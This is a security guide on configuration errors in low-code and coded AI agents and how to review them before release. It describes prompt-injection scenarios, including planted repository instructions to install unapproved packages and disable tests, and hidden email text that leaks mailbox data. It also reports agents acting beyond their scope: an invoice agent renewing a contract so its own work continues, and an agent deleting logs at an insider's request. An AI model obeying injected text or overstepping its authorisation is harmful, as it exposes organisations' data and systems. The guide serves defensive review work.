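# Misconfigured AI agents: common configuration errors and how to find them before deployment

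## What is configured in an AI agent, and what counts as a misconfiguration

An AI agent is a language model given instructions, data and tools so that it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. One agent might look up holiday entitlements for a company's staff, while another might read incoming invoices and enter them in the accounts. Before an agent goes live, somebody has to choose its model, the documents it may read, the systems it may change, the people who may use it and the account it uses to sign in to other systems. These choices make up the agent's configuration. A single poor choice can expose personnel files to every visitor to a website, even if the agent worked well in a demonstration.

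There are two common ways to build an agent. The builder of a low-code agent, who is often not a programmer, uses menus and plain-language instructions on a platform. Microsoft's *Copilot Studio overview* describes one such platform, Copilot Studio, as a graphical tool for people without much technical background, who describe the agent they want, add data and tools, test it and publish it. A high-code (or pro-code) agent is a program that its builder writes with a software framework, such as Google's Agent Development Kit, and runs on a cloud service or the company's own servers. Whoever builds and publishes an agent, in either way, is its maker.

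### The parts that someone has to set

*Inside Copilot Studio*, by BeyondTrust, a security firm that reverse-engineered the platform, divides an agent into its model, creator, identity, instructions, tools, knowledge and channels. A reviewer also needs to know who may use the agent on those channels (sharing) and where and how it runs (hosting).

The model writes the answers and selects the next step. Instructions are standing text that sets out for the model the agent's purpose, its limits and when to use each tool. Knowledge sources are the documents, websites and databases that supply facts for the answers. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as sending an email or changing a record. On low-code platforms, many tools are connectors, which are ready-made links to other systems with their own sign-in and policy controls. Microsoft's Power Platform, which includes Copilot Studio,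 has more than a thousand connectors. Tools can also come from an MCP server, a program that offers tools and data to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. To use any of these systems, the agent needs an identity, which may be a person's sign-in or a service identity (an account or role that belongs to the agent or its hosting service). Channels are the places where people use the agent, such as Teams or a public website.

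In Copilot Studio, most of these parts are pages or sections of one screen, as Microsoft's *Tour your agent in Copilot Studio* shows. In code, they are more spread out. In Google's *Simple agents with LlmAgent*, a few lines of Python set the model, instructions and tools for an agent that names capital cities. The account, network and sign-in check go in separate commands and deployment files, such as the commented sample that AWS provides for its agent-hosting service, Bedrock AgentCore.

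| Part | Low-code agent (Copilot Studio) | High-code agent (Google and AWS examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A choice from a list on the agent's Overview page | A name in the code, such as `gemini-flash-latest` |
| Instructions | A text section on the Overview page | A string in the code, under `instruction` |
| Knowledge sources | Files, sites and business systems from a menu, plus a switch for web search | Functions that query a database or website; read permission on a storage bucket |
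| Tools | Connectors, MCP servers and automated flows from the Tools page | A list of functions in the code, under `tools` |
| Identity | An application that the platform registers in Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in service; for each tool, a choice of whose sign-in to use | A cloud role (AWS) or service account (Google) in a deployment file or command |
| Channels | The Channels page: Teams, Slack, WhatsApp, websites | The web address of the running service and the protocol it accepts |
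| Sharing | A sign-in option, plus the people or groups who may chat | A sign-in check with a list of accepted client applications, or a flag that opens the service to all |
| Hosting | Microsoft's servers, in an environment whose rules an administrator sets | Program package, network, session length, logs and environment variables in a deployment file |

These settings differ in how strictly they limit the agent. An instruction never to reveal salaries is text that the model processes along with the rest of its input. If the agent has no permission to read the salary table, other software enforces that limit whatever the model produces. The difference matters because nobody can fully predict what the model will do. Google describes its agents' behaviour as non-deterministic because the model selects which tools to use, if any, during the task. In Copilot Studio, the maker can choose between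 classic and generative orchestration. Under classic orchestration, a tool runs only where the maker has placed it in a scripted conversation path, called a topic. Under generative orchestration, the model selects among tools, topics and knowledge sources and can call several in a row. A reviewer of an agent that uses generative orchestration therefore has to assume that any of its tools may run in any conversation.

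Copilot Studio agents can also have triggers, which start them without anyone opening a chat, for example when an email with an attachment arrives. Anyone who can send such an email can then reach the agent, even if the list of permitted users is short. An agent can pass work to other agents as well. Copilot Studio lists these as child agents on a separate page, while in Google's framework they are entries in the list of tools, where they are easy to overlook.

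Some settings depend on others. According to Microsoft, a maker who selects "No authentication" in Copilot Studio can no longer control who in the organisation can chat with the agent, because the sharing limits rely on sign-in. A new sign-in option takes effect only when the maker publishes the agent again, so until then the settings page and the live agent can differ. Administrators can also restrict the maker's choices. They can write a data policy, which is a rule on which connectors, tools or sign-in options agents in an environment may use, and Microsoft is previewing another control that limits the sign-in options for a whole environment. A published agent that violates this second control stops responding until its maker corrects it.

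Makers of high-code agents depend more on the defaults of their toolkit. In AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Construct Library*, a toolkit for describing deployments in code, the only required setting is the agent's program package. If the maker specifies nothing else, the toolkit creates a role for the agent, puts it on a public network and configures no logs. The AWS sample file comes from a different toolkit, which forces every agent onto a private network. Two teams could therefore deploy the same agent on the same AWS service with different network exposure, without either team having considered it.

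Sample commands have a similar effect. Google's *Deploy to Cloud Run* includes a command with a flag that opens the agent to callers who have not signed in, and a note to remove the flag for private services. A single command in Google's tutorial *How to deploy a gradio frontend app* assigns the agent's service account and opens the agent to the public.

### Misconfiguration, software vulnerability and model error

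The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *configuration settings* as the parameters that people can change in hardware, software or firmware and that affect a system's security or functions. It defines a *misconfiguration* as an "incorrect or suboptimal configuration" that may lead to vulnerabilities. For reviewing agents, it is more practical to define a misconfiguration narrowly, as a setting that works as the vendor designed it but gives people or the agent more access or freedom than the task needs.

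Suppose a maker gives a support agent an email tool to notify the help desk and lets the model fill in the recipient. The tool has no defect, but the agent is misconfigured because it can email any address when its task requires only one. Microsoft reports that makers often add email tools for testing or notifications without restricting recipients.

Under this definition, whether a setting is a misconfiguration depends on the agent's task. An agent that tells shoppers when a store opens can run without sign-in, but leaving sign-in off is a misconfiguration for an agent that reads staff records, even though the two settings pages look identical.

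A software vulnerability, in the narrow sense, is a flaw in the product itself. NIST's *vulnerability* entry broadly covers a weakness that a threat source could exploit, and NIST generally counts bad settings as vulnerabilities, but for one of its product-validation programmes it reserves the term for software flaws. Separating flaws from bad settings is useful in a review because different people have to fix them. For example, EchoLeak, listed in the public register of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, a ready-made assistant. BeyondTrust compares it to an attack in which hidden text in an email leads an assistant to pass private data from a mailbox to an outsider. The flaw was in the product, so Microsoft had to fix it. Settings, by contrast, are the customer's responsibility. Microsoft's terms make the customer "solely responsible for the design, development,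 and implementation" of an agent built in Copilot Studio.

Insecure defaults are harder to classify because the vendor chose them and the product works as designed. A pre-deployment review should treat them as misconfigurations, since the agent's maker can still change them before release.

A model can also make mistakes when its settings and software are sound. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent security, mentions agents playing the party game Werewolf that treated a dead player as alive because they no longer had the earlier part of the game in view. No setting will rule out such errors, but settings affect how much damage they do. An agent that mixes up two customers does little damage if it can only draft replies for a person to send, but the mistake costs money if the agent can issue refunds.

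### Least privilege, prompt injection and the confused deputy

The standard for "more than the task needs" is *least privilege*, an old rule of computer security. Under NIST's entry for the term, a system should restrict the access of users, "or processes acting on behalf of users", to the minimum that their assigned tasks require. An agent is such a process, and the rule has to cover its effective permissions, meaning everything it can read or do through its own identity, borrowed credentials, tools and other agents. The AWS sample file shows how easily permissions pile up. It attaches AWS's general read-only policy for its S3 storage service to the agent's role, along with a statement that allows reading from one named bucket. An agent whose task involves only that bucket needs only the statement.

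An excessive permission can go unused for years. Prompt injection is one way it can come into use. In such an attack, the agent treats text in a message, document or record as an instruction. Xu and colleagues attribute the weakness to how language models process text. The developer's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved web page arrive in one stream, and the model cannot reliably distinguish which parts carry authority. BeyondTrust lists web searches, uploaded files, code repositories and responses from other systems among the places where an attacker can plant such text. Microsoft says Copilot Studio scans for common injection attempts, but Xu and colleagues cite analyses that expect the weakness to persist in some form and advise designing systems to withstand it.

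The open recipient field is dangerous because a message to the support agent could contain text that leads the model to email a customer's history to an outside address. If the maker had fixed the recipient, the same text might still have misled the model, but the email would have gone to the help desk.

Harm can also occur without injection. Someone who lacks the authority to do something may get a program that has it to act for them. Such a program is called a confused deputy. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. Because the compiler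 had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the company's billing records.

In Hardy's account, the compiler's code was correct when his colleagues wrote it and became wrong when they gave the compiler the extra permission. From then on, the compiler held authority from two sources, its own and the user's, and could not keep them separate. The error was effectively a misconfiguration, and it was hard to correct. Each new restriction on opening files broke some legitimate program, and a command for switching between the two authorities soon proved insufficient because some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred to give a program a permission tied to the particular file it should write.

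Agents easily end up in the same position. BeyondTrust describes a hypothetical agent that answers questions on Slack about tickets in Jira, a system for tracking work. If the agent runs on maker credentials (the maker's own sign-in, stored in the agent and used for everyone who talks to it), a guest contractor on Slack can read any ticket the maker can read. The contractor doesn't have to trick the agent and may not know anything is wrong. The same request would fail if the agent used end-user credentials, the sign-in of the person asking. Xu and colleagues apply Hardy's idea to agents in general and stress that a manipulated agent uses its tools to take a wrong action, whereas a manipulated chatbot produces wrong text.

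### Microsoft's list of ten

In February 2026, Microsoft's Defender security researchers, with the Copilot Studio team, published a list of ten misconfigurations that they describe as common in real environments. They attribute these to four gaps: overexposure, weak authentication boundaries, unsafe orchestration (the model has too much choice or too few limits on its actions) and missing lifecycle governance (nobody looks after the agent over time). Several misconfigurations fit more than one gap, so matching them takes some judgement. The high-code equivalents are an interpretation and not part of Microsoft's list.

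| No. | Misconfiguration | Impact, according to Microsoft | Closest gap | High-code equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sharing with the entire organisation or broad groups | Unintended access, misuse, larger attack surface | Overexposure | Yes: a sign-in check that accepts every account |
| 2 | No sign-in requirement | Public exposure, unauthorised access, data leakage | Weak authentication boundaries | Yes: a deployment flag that allows anonymous calls |
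| 3 | Direct web (HTTP) requests with risky settings | Bypassed governance, insecure communication, unintended access to other systems | Unsafe orchestration | In part: direct requests are normal in code |
| 4 | Email tools that can carry data out | Data loss through prompt injection or misconfiguration | Unsafe orchestration | Yes: an email function with an open recipient field |
| 5 | Dormant connections, actions or agents | Hidden attack surface, stale privileged access | Missing lifecycle governance | Yes: unused services, roles and functions |
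| 6 | Maker credentials | Privilege escalation, no separation of duties | Weak authentication boundaries | In part: a developer's key, or one broad service identity for all callers |
| 7 | Hard-coded credentials | Credential leakage, unauthorised access to systems | Weak authentication boundaries | Yes: passwords or keys in source code |
| 8 | MCP tools | Undocumented access paths, unintended interactions | Missing lifecycle governance | Yes: MCP servers among the agent's tools |
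| 9 | Generative orchestration without instructions | Prompt abuse, drifting behaviour, unintended actions | Unsafe orchestration | Yes: an empty instruction string |
| 10 | No active owner | Outdated logic, unmanaged access | Missing lifecycle governance | Yes: a running service whose owner has left |

Eight of the ten misconfigurations carry over to high-code agents more or less directly. The other two, direct web requests and maker credentials, take a different form. On a low-code platform, a direct web request is suspect because it bypasses the connectors and their controls. A high-code agent may have no connectors, in which case network rules and code review have to control its web requests. It is also less likely to use its maker's personal sign-in, because it normally runs under a service identity. But if that identity has wide access and the agent uses it for every caller, a caller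 with few rights gains as much access as they would through maker credentials.

Microsoft pairs every item on the list with search queries for its own Defender product. It doesn't say how many agents its researchers examined or what share had each fault, so the list is decent evidence of what goes wrong in Copilot Studio but little evidence of how often. Some items, such as having an MCP tool (item 8), are not faults in themselves, and Microsoft's query finds agents with an MCP tool so that someone can check whether they still need it. Agents mostly become dormant or lose their owners after release, so the most a pre-deployment review can do about those problems is record an owner and a date for the next check.

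According to Microsoft, most of the faults arise during ordinary work. Makers turn off sign-in for a test and forget to turn it back on, paste in a key while debugging, copy a sample request, or keep a default because it is convenient. The faults also tend to occur together. Microsoft's example, a simple help-desk agent, has more than half of the ten faults.

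## Setting up the review: the agent's record, its owner and the depth of checking

A reviewer can't tell whether a setting is a misconfiguration until somebody has written down the agent's task. A pre-deployment review therefore starts with a short record of the agent: its purpose, owner, users, data, tools, identities and channels, and the worst action it could take. The reviewer compares the settings with this record in every later step. After release, the security team can use the record to see whom to call when the agent misbehaves.

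### What goes into the record

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for heads of security, recommends an inventory of this kind for pilot agents as well as those in production. The stated purpose has to be narrow enough to rule some actions out. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent that processes invoices finds that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its own work can continue. The vendor and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but the renewal commits the company to a new contract. If the record gives the purpose as "handles invoices", nobody can tell whether the agent may do this. The renewal would be clearly ruled out if the record said "enters approved invoices from existing suppliers and makes no new commitments".

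The reviewer should work out the agent's worst action from its permissions, however modest its purpose. OpenAI uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most consequential result an agent can produce before another, independent decision has to be made. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other national cyber agencies, describes a scenario in which a company gives an agent broad write access across the file system so that it can install security patches. An insider without administrator rights asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The worst action of this patching agent is to delete files across the company's devices, including the logs that would show what happened.

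An agent's worst possible action can also be reading data. OpenAI describes an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies, which a person approves before they go out. The approval limits what the agent can send, but the agent has already read sensitive records by then, and the data could still leave by other routes. The record should therefore include the worst disclosure the agent could cause as well as the worst change it could make.

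For a low-code agent, much of the record comes from the platform's inventory. *Discover and protect your Copilot Studio AI Agents (Preview)*, from Microsoft, explains how Microsoft Defender finds all the custom Copilot Studio agents in an organisation. The feature needs either an Agent 365 licence or separate licences for Defender for Cloud Apps and Copilot Studio. Two administrators also have to switch it on, one in Defender and the other in Power Platform. If their teams rarely talk to each other, the inventory may not exist. The inventory also leaves out agents built on other companies' platforms.

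Nobody keeps a comparable list of coded agents by default, so the reviewer has to assemble the record from code repositories, deployment files and cloud roles. These sources can differ. For example, an engineer may have added a permission to the role by hand during testing without changing the deployment file, so the reviewer should check the role's current permissions in the cloud account. The record should also include sign-ins outside the role. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to include keys, authenticated sessions and permissions granted by users when they estimate the damage an agent could do.

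| Entry | Source for a Copilot Studio agent | Source for a coded agent | What the reviewer still has to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The maker, then the agent's instructions | Design document, then the instruction string | What must the agent never do? |
| Owner | Defender inventory | Repository and cloud account | Does this person still work here and accept the role? |
| Users | Sign-in option and sharing list | Sign-in check in the deployment file | Who needs the agent for their work? |
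| Data | Knowledge sources and web-search switch | Query functions and the role's read permissions | Does a shared folder hold more than the task needs? |
| Tools | Tools page and list of child agents | Tool list in the code | Which tools did the maker add only for a test? |
| Identities | Registered application and sign-in choice for each tool | Cloud role or service account, plus any keys | Who else uses the same account? |
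| Channels | Channels page and triggers | Web address, schedules and events that start the agent | Can anyone start it without opening a chat? |
| Worst action | All the rows above | All the rows above | Could someone undo it, and how quickly would they notice? |

### How many agents have no record

Several companies that sell products for controlling agents have published figures on how fast agents are spreading and how poorly their owners keep track of them. The most striking growth figure comes from BeyondTrust, which found 466.7% more AI agents in businesses than a year earlier (Lagonsin, 2026, *BeyondTrust warns of 467% rise in enterprise AI agents*). The data came from BeyondTrust's own identity-security product, and Lagonsin gives neither the number of businesses nor the starting count. An increase from three agents to 17 would give the same percentage. BeyondTrust also found organisations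 with more than 1,000 agents, many of which their security teams didn't know about.

Microsoft's figure has a clearer method but a low threshold. According to its *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents*, more than 80% of the 500 largest US companies use active agents built with low-code tools. Microsoft measured this from its own usage data for Copilot Studio and a simpler product, Agent Builder, over the last 28 days of November 2025. It counts an agent as active if it is in production and had at least one exchange with a user or one run of its own during that period. By that definition, a single question from one employee could put a company in the count. Microsoft also reports that 29% of employees have used unsanctioned agents for work, but this comes from a survey it commissioned of more than 1,700 data security professionals, so it is an indirect measure of what other employees do.

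The best evidence on oversight is a survey of 202 technology and security leaders by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates for Cequence Security. Mascellino (2026) reports in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* that 65% of the respondents' organisations had seen an agent act outside its intended scope, and 29% reported a measurable impact. About 47% had no reliable inventory of their agents, and just over 46% could not easily produce a full record of what a given agent had done in the previous 30 days. ServiceNow's poll of security leaders produced a higher figure for incidents. Kelly (2026) reports in *88% of UK firms have had an "agentic security incident"* that only 36% of those polled could contain an incident within 24 hours.

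These surveys measure different things, and none measures how many agents went live with a bad setting. "Out of scope" can cover anything from a strange answer to a wrong payment. The inventory figure is easier to interpret because respondents were describing their own records. If it is roughly right, about half of organisations would have to start a review programme by finding their agents.

### Three questions that set the depth

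An organisation with hundreds of agents can't examine each one for a week. Three questions help decide where to spend the time:

1. Does the agent read private data or have access to sensitive systems?
2. Does it take in text from outsiders?
3. Can it send anything out or change anything?

The questions come from Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which builds on a policy for the Chromium browser and on the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta". Under Meta's rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session. If it needs all three, a person should approve its actions, or the maker should add another reliable check. The limit exists because prompt injection does the most harm when hostile text reaches the agent, the agent has something worth stealing or damaging, and it has a way to act. An attacker can't complete the attack if any one of these is missing.

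Meta wrote the rule for people who design agents and did not attach levels of review to it. A reviewer can adapt it as follows:

- **No or one "yes":** a short review of the record, the people who can reach the agent and the credentials it uses.
- **Two:** a full review of every permission, tool and connected agent.
- **Three:** a full review, tests with hostile text, and either a redesign that removes one "yes" or supervised mode, in which a person must approve a tool call before it runs.

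If the worst action is damaging, regulated or hard to reverse, the review should move up a level regardless of the count. This is needed because Meta's rule covers only the most severe results of prompt injection and explicitly excludes agents' own mistakes and excessive privileges, which can do just as much harm.

| Agent | Private data or sensitive systems? | Text from outsiders? | Can send or change? | Depth |
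|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop agent that gives opening hours on a public website | No | Yes, from every visitor | No | Short |
| Internal coding agent with access to production systems | Yes | No, if a filter works | Yes | Full, moved up a level |
| Invoice agent that reads suppliers' emails and posts to the accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Full, with tests and supervised mode |

The shop agent has the most public audience but needs the least checking. The reviewer mainly has to confirm that each "no" answer is correct, for instance that the agent reads the published web pages and not a shared folder that also holds staff rotas.

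The coding agent is one of Meta's own examples. A filter keeps outside text away from it by checking who wrote everything it reads, and people review cases where the filter has wrongly blocked something. The "no" in the table depends entirely on that filter. OpenAI describes a coding agent that finds hostile instructions in a private repository, telling it to install an unapproved software package and switch off a security test. Its remedy is to let the agent propose a change but not merge it, and to have the repository's rules block the unsafe parts. Even with a perfect filter, Meta's coding agent could break a production system by mistake, so its review moves up a level.

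For the invoice agent, the reviewer can look for a "yes" answer that could become a "no". The first two have to stay, because suppliers write the invoices and the agent can't match an invoice without the supplier's records. The third can change if the agent only prepares entries and a member of the accounts staff posts them. An injected instruction then can't affect the accounts unless that person posts the entry. Meta warns that this check can also fail, since people sometimes confirm a warning without reading it.

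The answers have to describe what the settings allow, even if the maker never intended it. An agent that tells staff their holiday entitlement reads private data, and that may be all it does. If the maker turns on web search, the agent also takes in text from strangers and needs a full review instead of a short one.

### Who approves the release

Every agent needs an owner, a named person who answers for it after release. The maker can be the owner but should not be the only person to approve the agent. The maker knows the task best but also chose the settings, so they are likely to miss a bad setting that came from their own mistaken assumption. Makers also have trouble noticing settings left over from testing, because they remember switching them on for good reasons.

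In the EMA survey, 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% set agents up with least privilege. The respondents were managers rather than the people who build agents, but the gap is a good reason to have someone check the actual permissions before signing off.

For a short review, one person from the team that runs the platform can be the second approver. For a full review, the owner of each system the agent reads or changes should also agree, because that person knows which records are sensitive. An agent with three "yes" answers also needs a security reviewer and a manager with the authority to accept the remaining risk. Microsoft argues that legal, compliance and human resources staff share responsibility for governing agents. Involving them makes sense for an agent that screens job applicants but is unnecessary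 for the one that gives opening hours. OpenAI cautions that controls that obstruct legitimate work can drive people towards less governed tools, so a slow review process for simple agents could lead to more of the unrecorded agents it is meant to prevent.

Separate environments make the approval harder to bypass. The maker builds and tests in a development environment with invented or harmless data, and someone else moves the approved version to production, where the maker cannot edit it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend testing an agent in an isolated environment before production, then releasing it in phases, with more access and independence as evidence accumulates. The separation works only if the credentials are separate too, because a development agent that signs in with a production account can alter real records. After the move, the reviewer should compare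 the production settings with the approved record, since the move may change an account, a web address or a sign-in option.

### Changes that end an approval

An approval applies to one version of the agent in one setting. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only at first deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's authority to change contracts and approve payments. The agencies call this a confused deputy. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step.

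OpenAI recommends a new review when an agent gains tools, data, autonomy or a different place to run. Four changes should always end an approval:

- **A new tool.** It can change the answer to the third question and may combine badly with existing tools. Access to sensitive data and an email tool may each look harmless, but together they provide a way to leak the data.
- **Wider sharing.** An agent that was safe for ten accountants may hold data that the rest of the company shouldn't see. If the new users include the public, the second answer changes too.
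- **A new model.** The permissions stay the same, but earlier behaviour tests no longer describe the agent. A model name such as `gemini-flash-latest` can lead to a new version without any edit to the agent, so the record should give the exact version where the service allows it.
- **A departed owner.** Nobody is left to answer for the agent, so the approval should lapse until someone else accepts the role.

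In Copilot Studio, publication is a convenient point to check for changes because an agent can't alter its own logic without being republished, according to Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*. But some changes happen outside the agent. OpenAI mentions a read-only connector that gains a write action after its supplier updates it, and recommends keeping the new action blocked until its owner has reviewed it. A colleague might also save confidential files in a folder that the agent already reads. The record therefore also needs an expiry date, perhaps six months away for an agent with three "yes" answers and a year for the rest.

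The expiry date is also the simplest defence against dormant and ownerless agents, both of which are on Microsoft's list. EMA found that companies had paused or ended about 30% of their agent pilots, and that many of these agents still had their credentials and production access from the trial. A failed pilot can be a greater risk than a live agent because nobody is watching it.

When an inventory turns up an agent that nobody recognises, the review team should look for an owner and disable the agent if it can't find one. The team can then wait to see whether anyone misses the agent before deleting it. Microsoft's 28-day activity test is a reasonable first filter for dormant agents, although an agent that helps with annual tax returns will fail it for most of the year. Someone also has to revoke a disabled agent's credentials and remove its permissions because, according to OpenAI, ending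 an agent's task may not cancel access tokens that other services have already received.

### Official and industry guidance on release

The strictest advice comes from the six cyber agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber agency, announced their joint guidance on 1 May 2026. The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They want a threat model (an analysis of who might attack the agent and how), a policy that names who owns the risk, and human approval for high-impact actions. They also recommend keeping a trusted register of agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and refusing access to any agent that isn't in it.

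Taken literally, this advice rules out the invoice agent and probably the coding agent. But OpenAI and Meta, which both develop AI agents, accept sensitive work if independent controls limit the damage. Many companies have already made the same choice, with 46% of EMA's respondents extending agents across several departments and production processes. A company can reasonably do this, but its approvers should record that they are departing from the agencies' advice and which control makes the risk acceptable.

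The NCSC, one of the six agencies, added interim advice on 20 August 2026 after AI models acted without authorisation in several incidents. It advises organisations to decide first how much autonomy the agent needs, then build a threat model covering its prompts, tools, networks and the services it can reach. Each agent should have its own identity, a named person responsible for its operation and, where possible, credentials that expire quickly. The NCSC also warns against relying only on safeguards built into the model or the agent framework. It is still preparing formal guidance to replace this advice.

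OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes widely used lists of software risks, released its first list for agents in December 2025, drawing on more than 100 experts and practitioners. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) presents it as a response to the shift from chatbots to agents that plan and act. The 2026 edition covers hijacked goals, misused tools, abused identities and privileges, compromised third-party components, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust, and rogue agents. The list names risks, so a team would have to turn each item into a check before using it as a release test. Its most useful idea for the agent's record is "least agency", which Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* summarises as giving an agent only the minimum autonomy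 for safe, bounded tasks. This goes further than least privilege, because an agent that needs permission to issue refunds may not need to issue them without asking.

AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP01 Integrate AI-powered vulnerability scanning across the development lifecycle* advises teams to review design documents before anyone writes code, then each proposed code change, and finally the running application. It lists waiting until deployment to scan as a common mistake, because faults found late cost more to fix. The advice is sound for agents written in code, although AWS recommends its own product for all three stages.

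NIST is still working out the basics of agent identity. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), NIST asked the industry, among other things, what information an agent's identity must contain and whether it should be fixed or change with each task. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026). In August, NIST wrote that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates them. Booth continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

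*Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, proposes short-lived identities for agents. These would limit the damage from a stolen credential, but an investigator who finds one in a log six months later would still have to work out which agent used it and who was responsible. Until there is a standard for agent identities, each agent's record needs a permanent reference number, and the agent's logs should include that number next to the temporary identity in use.

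## Checking who can reach the agent

Once the record lists the people who need the agent, the reviewer can compare that list with the people who can reach it. The second group is often larger, because there are usually several ways to reach an agent and its maker may have thought about only one.

An entrance is any way a person or program can send input to the agent. For a Copilot Studio agent, Microsoft lists chat channels that include Teams, Microsoft 365 Copilot, SharePoint, the company's own website, mobile apps, Slack and Telegram. Microsoft also hosts a ready-made demo website where colleagues can try the agent. The web channels connect through a programming interface called Direct Line, which other software can also call. A high-code agent has a network address, and its control panel and MCP servers often have their own. Triggers, such as an incoming email, are also entrances.

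According to Microsoft's *Configure web and Direct Line channel security*, a new Copilot Studio agent is immediately available on the demo website and custom website channels to anyone who knows its ID, before its maker has configured any channels. The sign-in option normally keeps strangers out. New agents use Microsoft sign-in by default, and in the 2026 tests behind SPGuides' tutorial *Publish a Copilot Studio Agent to a Demo Website*, the demo website stayed unavailable until the testers changed that option.

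### Sharing with the whole organisation

When an agent requires Microsoft sign-in, its maker decides who can chat with it by sharing it. Microsoft's *Share agents with other users* lists the choices as named people, security groups or everyone in the organisation. Sharing with everyone takes a few clicks, and Copilot Studio doesn't email them about it, so a maker can open an agent to thousands of colleagues without any of them noticing. In Agent Builder, any user can share agents with the whole organisation unless an administrator restricts this.

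Broad sharing does the most damage when the agent holds its own copy of private data. Suppose a payroll clerk uploads a spreadsheet of salary bands as a knowledge source. Only the payroll team can open the original, but Copilot Studio stores the uploaded copy with the agent, which can use it to answer anyone allowed to chat. Microsoft also warns that people who don't know what an agent is for may trigger sensitive actions by accident, and that an attacker with one ordinary employee's account can use the agent as a way in.

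The reviewer should check the co-authors on the sharing list as well as the users. A co-author can edit the agent, publish it and share it further, so one careless co-author can give access to people the list was meant to exclude. Some people may also be able to read other users' conversations. By default only administrators have the role that allows this, but anyone given it can read the transcripts of every agent shared with them in that environment. If an agent answers questions about sick leave, for example, its transcripts may be more sensitive than its knowledge sources.

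Administrators can forbid sharing with security groups or cap the number of users per agent. These limits work only if the agent requires users to sign in, and Microsoft notes that they don't remove access people already have. A company that introduces a cap of 50 users today still has to check its older agents one by one.

### The "No authentication" option

Makers often turn sign-in off for a test because the demo website doesn't work with the default option. Microsoft's *Exercise*, a training page for new makers, tells learners who can't find the demo link to select "No authentication" and ignore the warning that appears when they publish. The exercise ends without a step for turning sign-in back on. Makers who follow it practise ignoring a warning that could help them catch the mistake. Pluto Security, a firm that tested the platform, advises makers to turn sign-in back on and publish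 again after every demo.

People also choose "No authentication" for convenience. SPGuides explains that the standard code for embedding an agent in a web page works only with this setting, even on an internal SharePoint site. Staff have to sign in to see the page, so the agent looks internal. But the agent's own link doesn't pass through SharePoint, and anyone who has it can start a chat.

Makers can also misread the option as harmless, since Microsoft writes in its guide to the sign-in settings that an agent without authentication "can only access public information and resources". But Copilot Studio can't detect that an uploaded file is confidential, so it won't hold the file back, and Microsoft states elsewhere that agents can share uploaded knowledge with unauthenticated users. The agent loses any tool that needs the user's own credentials, but tools with stored credentials can keep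 working. Pluto Security found that an anonymous visitor to the demo website could do anything a signed-in user could, except use the Computer Use feature, which lets an agent operate a browser. The visitor could list the agent's tools and have it send requests to any public web address.

In an example from Microsoft, the maker of a help-desk agent makes a related mistake by skipping sign-in because the agent is "only" for internal use and the data belongs to employees anyway. Without sign-in, the agent can't distinguish an employee from anyone else.

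There is good evidence that strangers can find an agent even when its maker hasn't shared the link, a precaution some makers rely on. In *Agentic Recon*, the agent security firm Zenity Labs reports finding tens of thousands of Copilot Studio agents from outside the companies that own them, because the addresses follow predictable patterns. That count includes agents that require sign-in, and Zenity points out that a publicly accessible agent isn't necessarily a vulnerability. One agent, however, exposed a confidential document from a Fortune 500 company. Pluto Security found three production agents within seconds through search engines that index internet-connected systems. Neither firm reports what share of agents gave private data to strangers or how many companies have leaked something.

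Zenity says Copilot Studio agents were public by default until Microsoft changed this after Zenity presented its research in 2024. Older agents deserve an extra check because their makers may never have chosen to make them public.

Microsoft recommends "No authentication" for most agents on public websites, such as the shop's opening-hours agent. Such an agent must only have access to things that any stranger may use.

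### Public services without sign-in

High-code agents have no sharing page, so the equivalent mistakes occur in network settings and installation files. In May 2026, Microsoft used the term *exploitable misconfiguration* for a configuration issue that combines public exposure, such as a web page or programming interface that anyone on the internet can reach, with missing or weak authentication and authorisation. Attackers can use this combination to run code, read sensitive data or tamper with the system, often without sophisticated techniques. The definition excludes public services with proper access checks and unprotected services on closed networks, although a single network change can expose the latter.

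Microsoft's clearest case is Mage AI, an open-source platform for building data and AI pipelines. Its official installation package for Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across a group of servers (a cluster), put the application on the internet with no sign-in. The application's web page let visitors run commands, and the service account behind it had, in effect, administrator rights over the whole cluster. Anyone who found the page could therefore take over everything else on those servers. Attackers exploited this setup. After Microsoft reported it, Mage AI turned sign-in on by default. Companies that installed the earlier version should still check their settings, because a new default doesn't necessarily change an existing installation.

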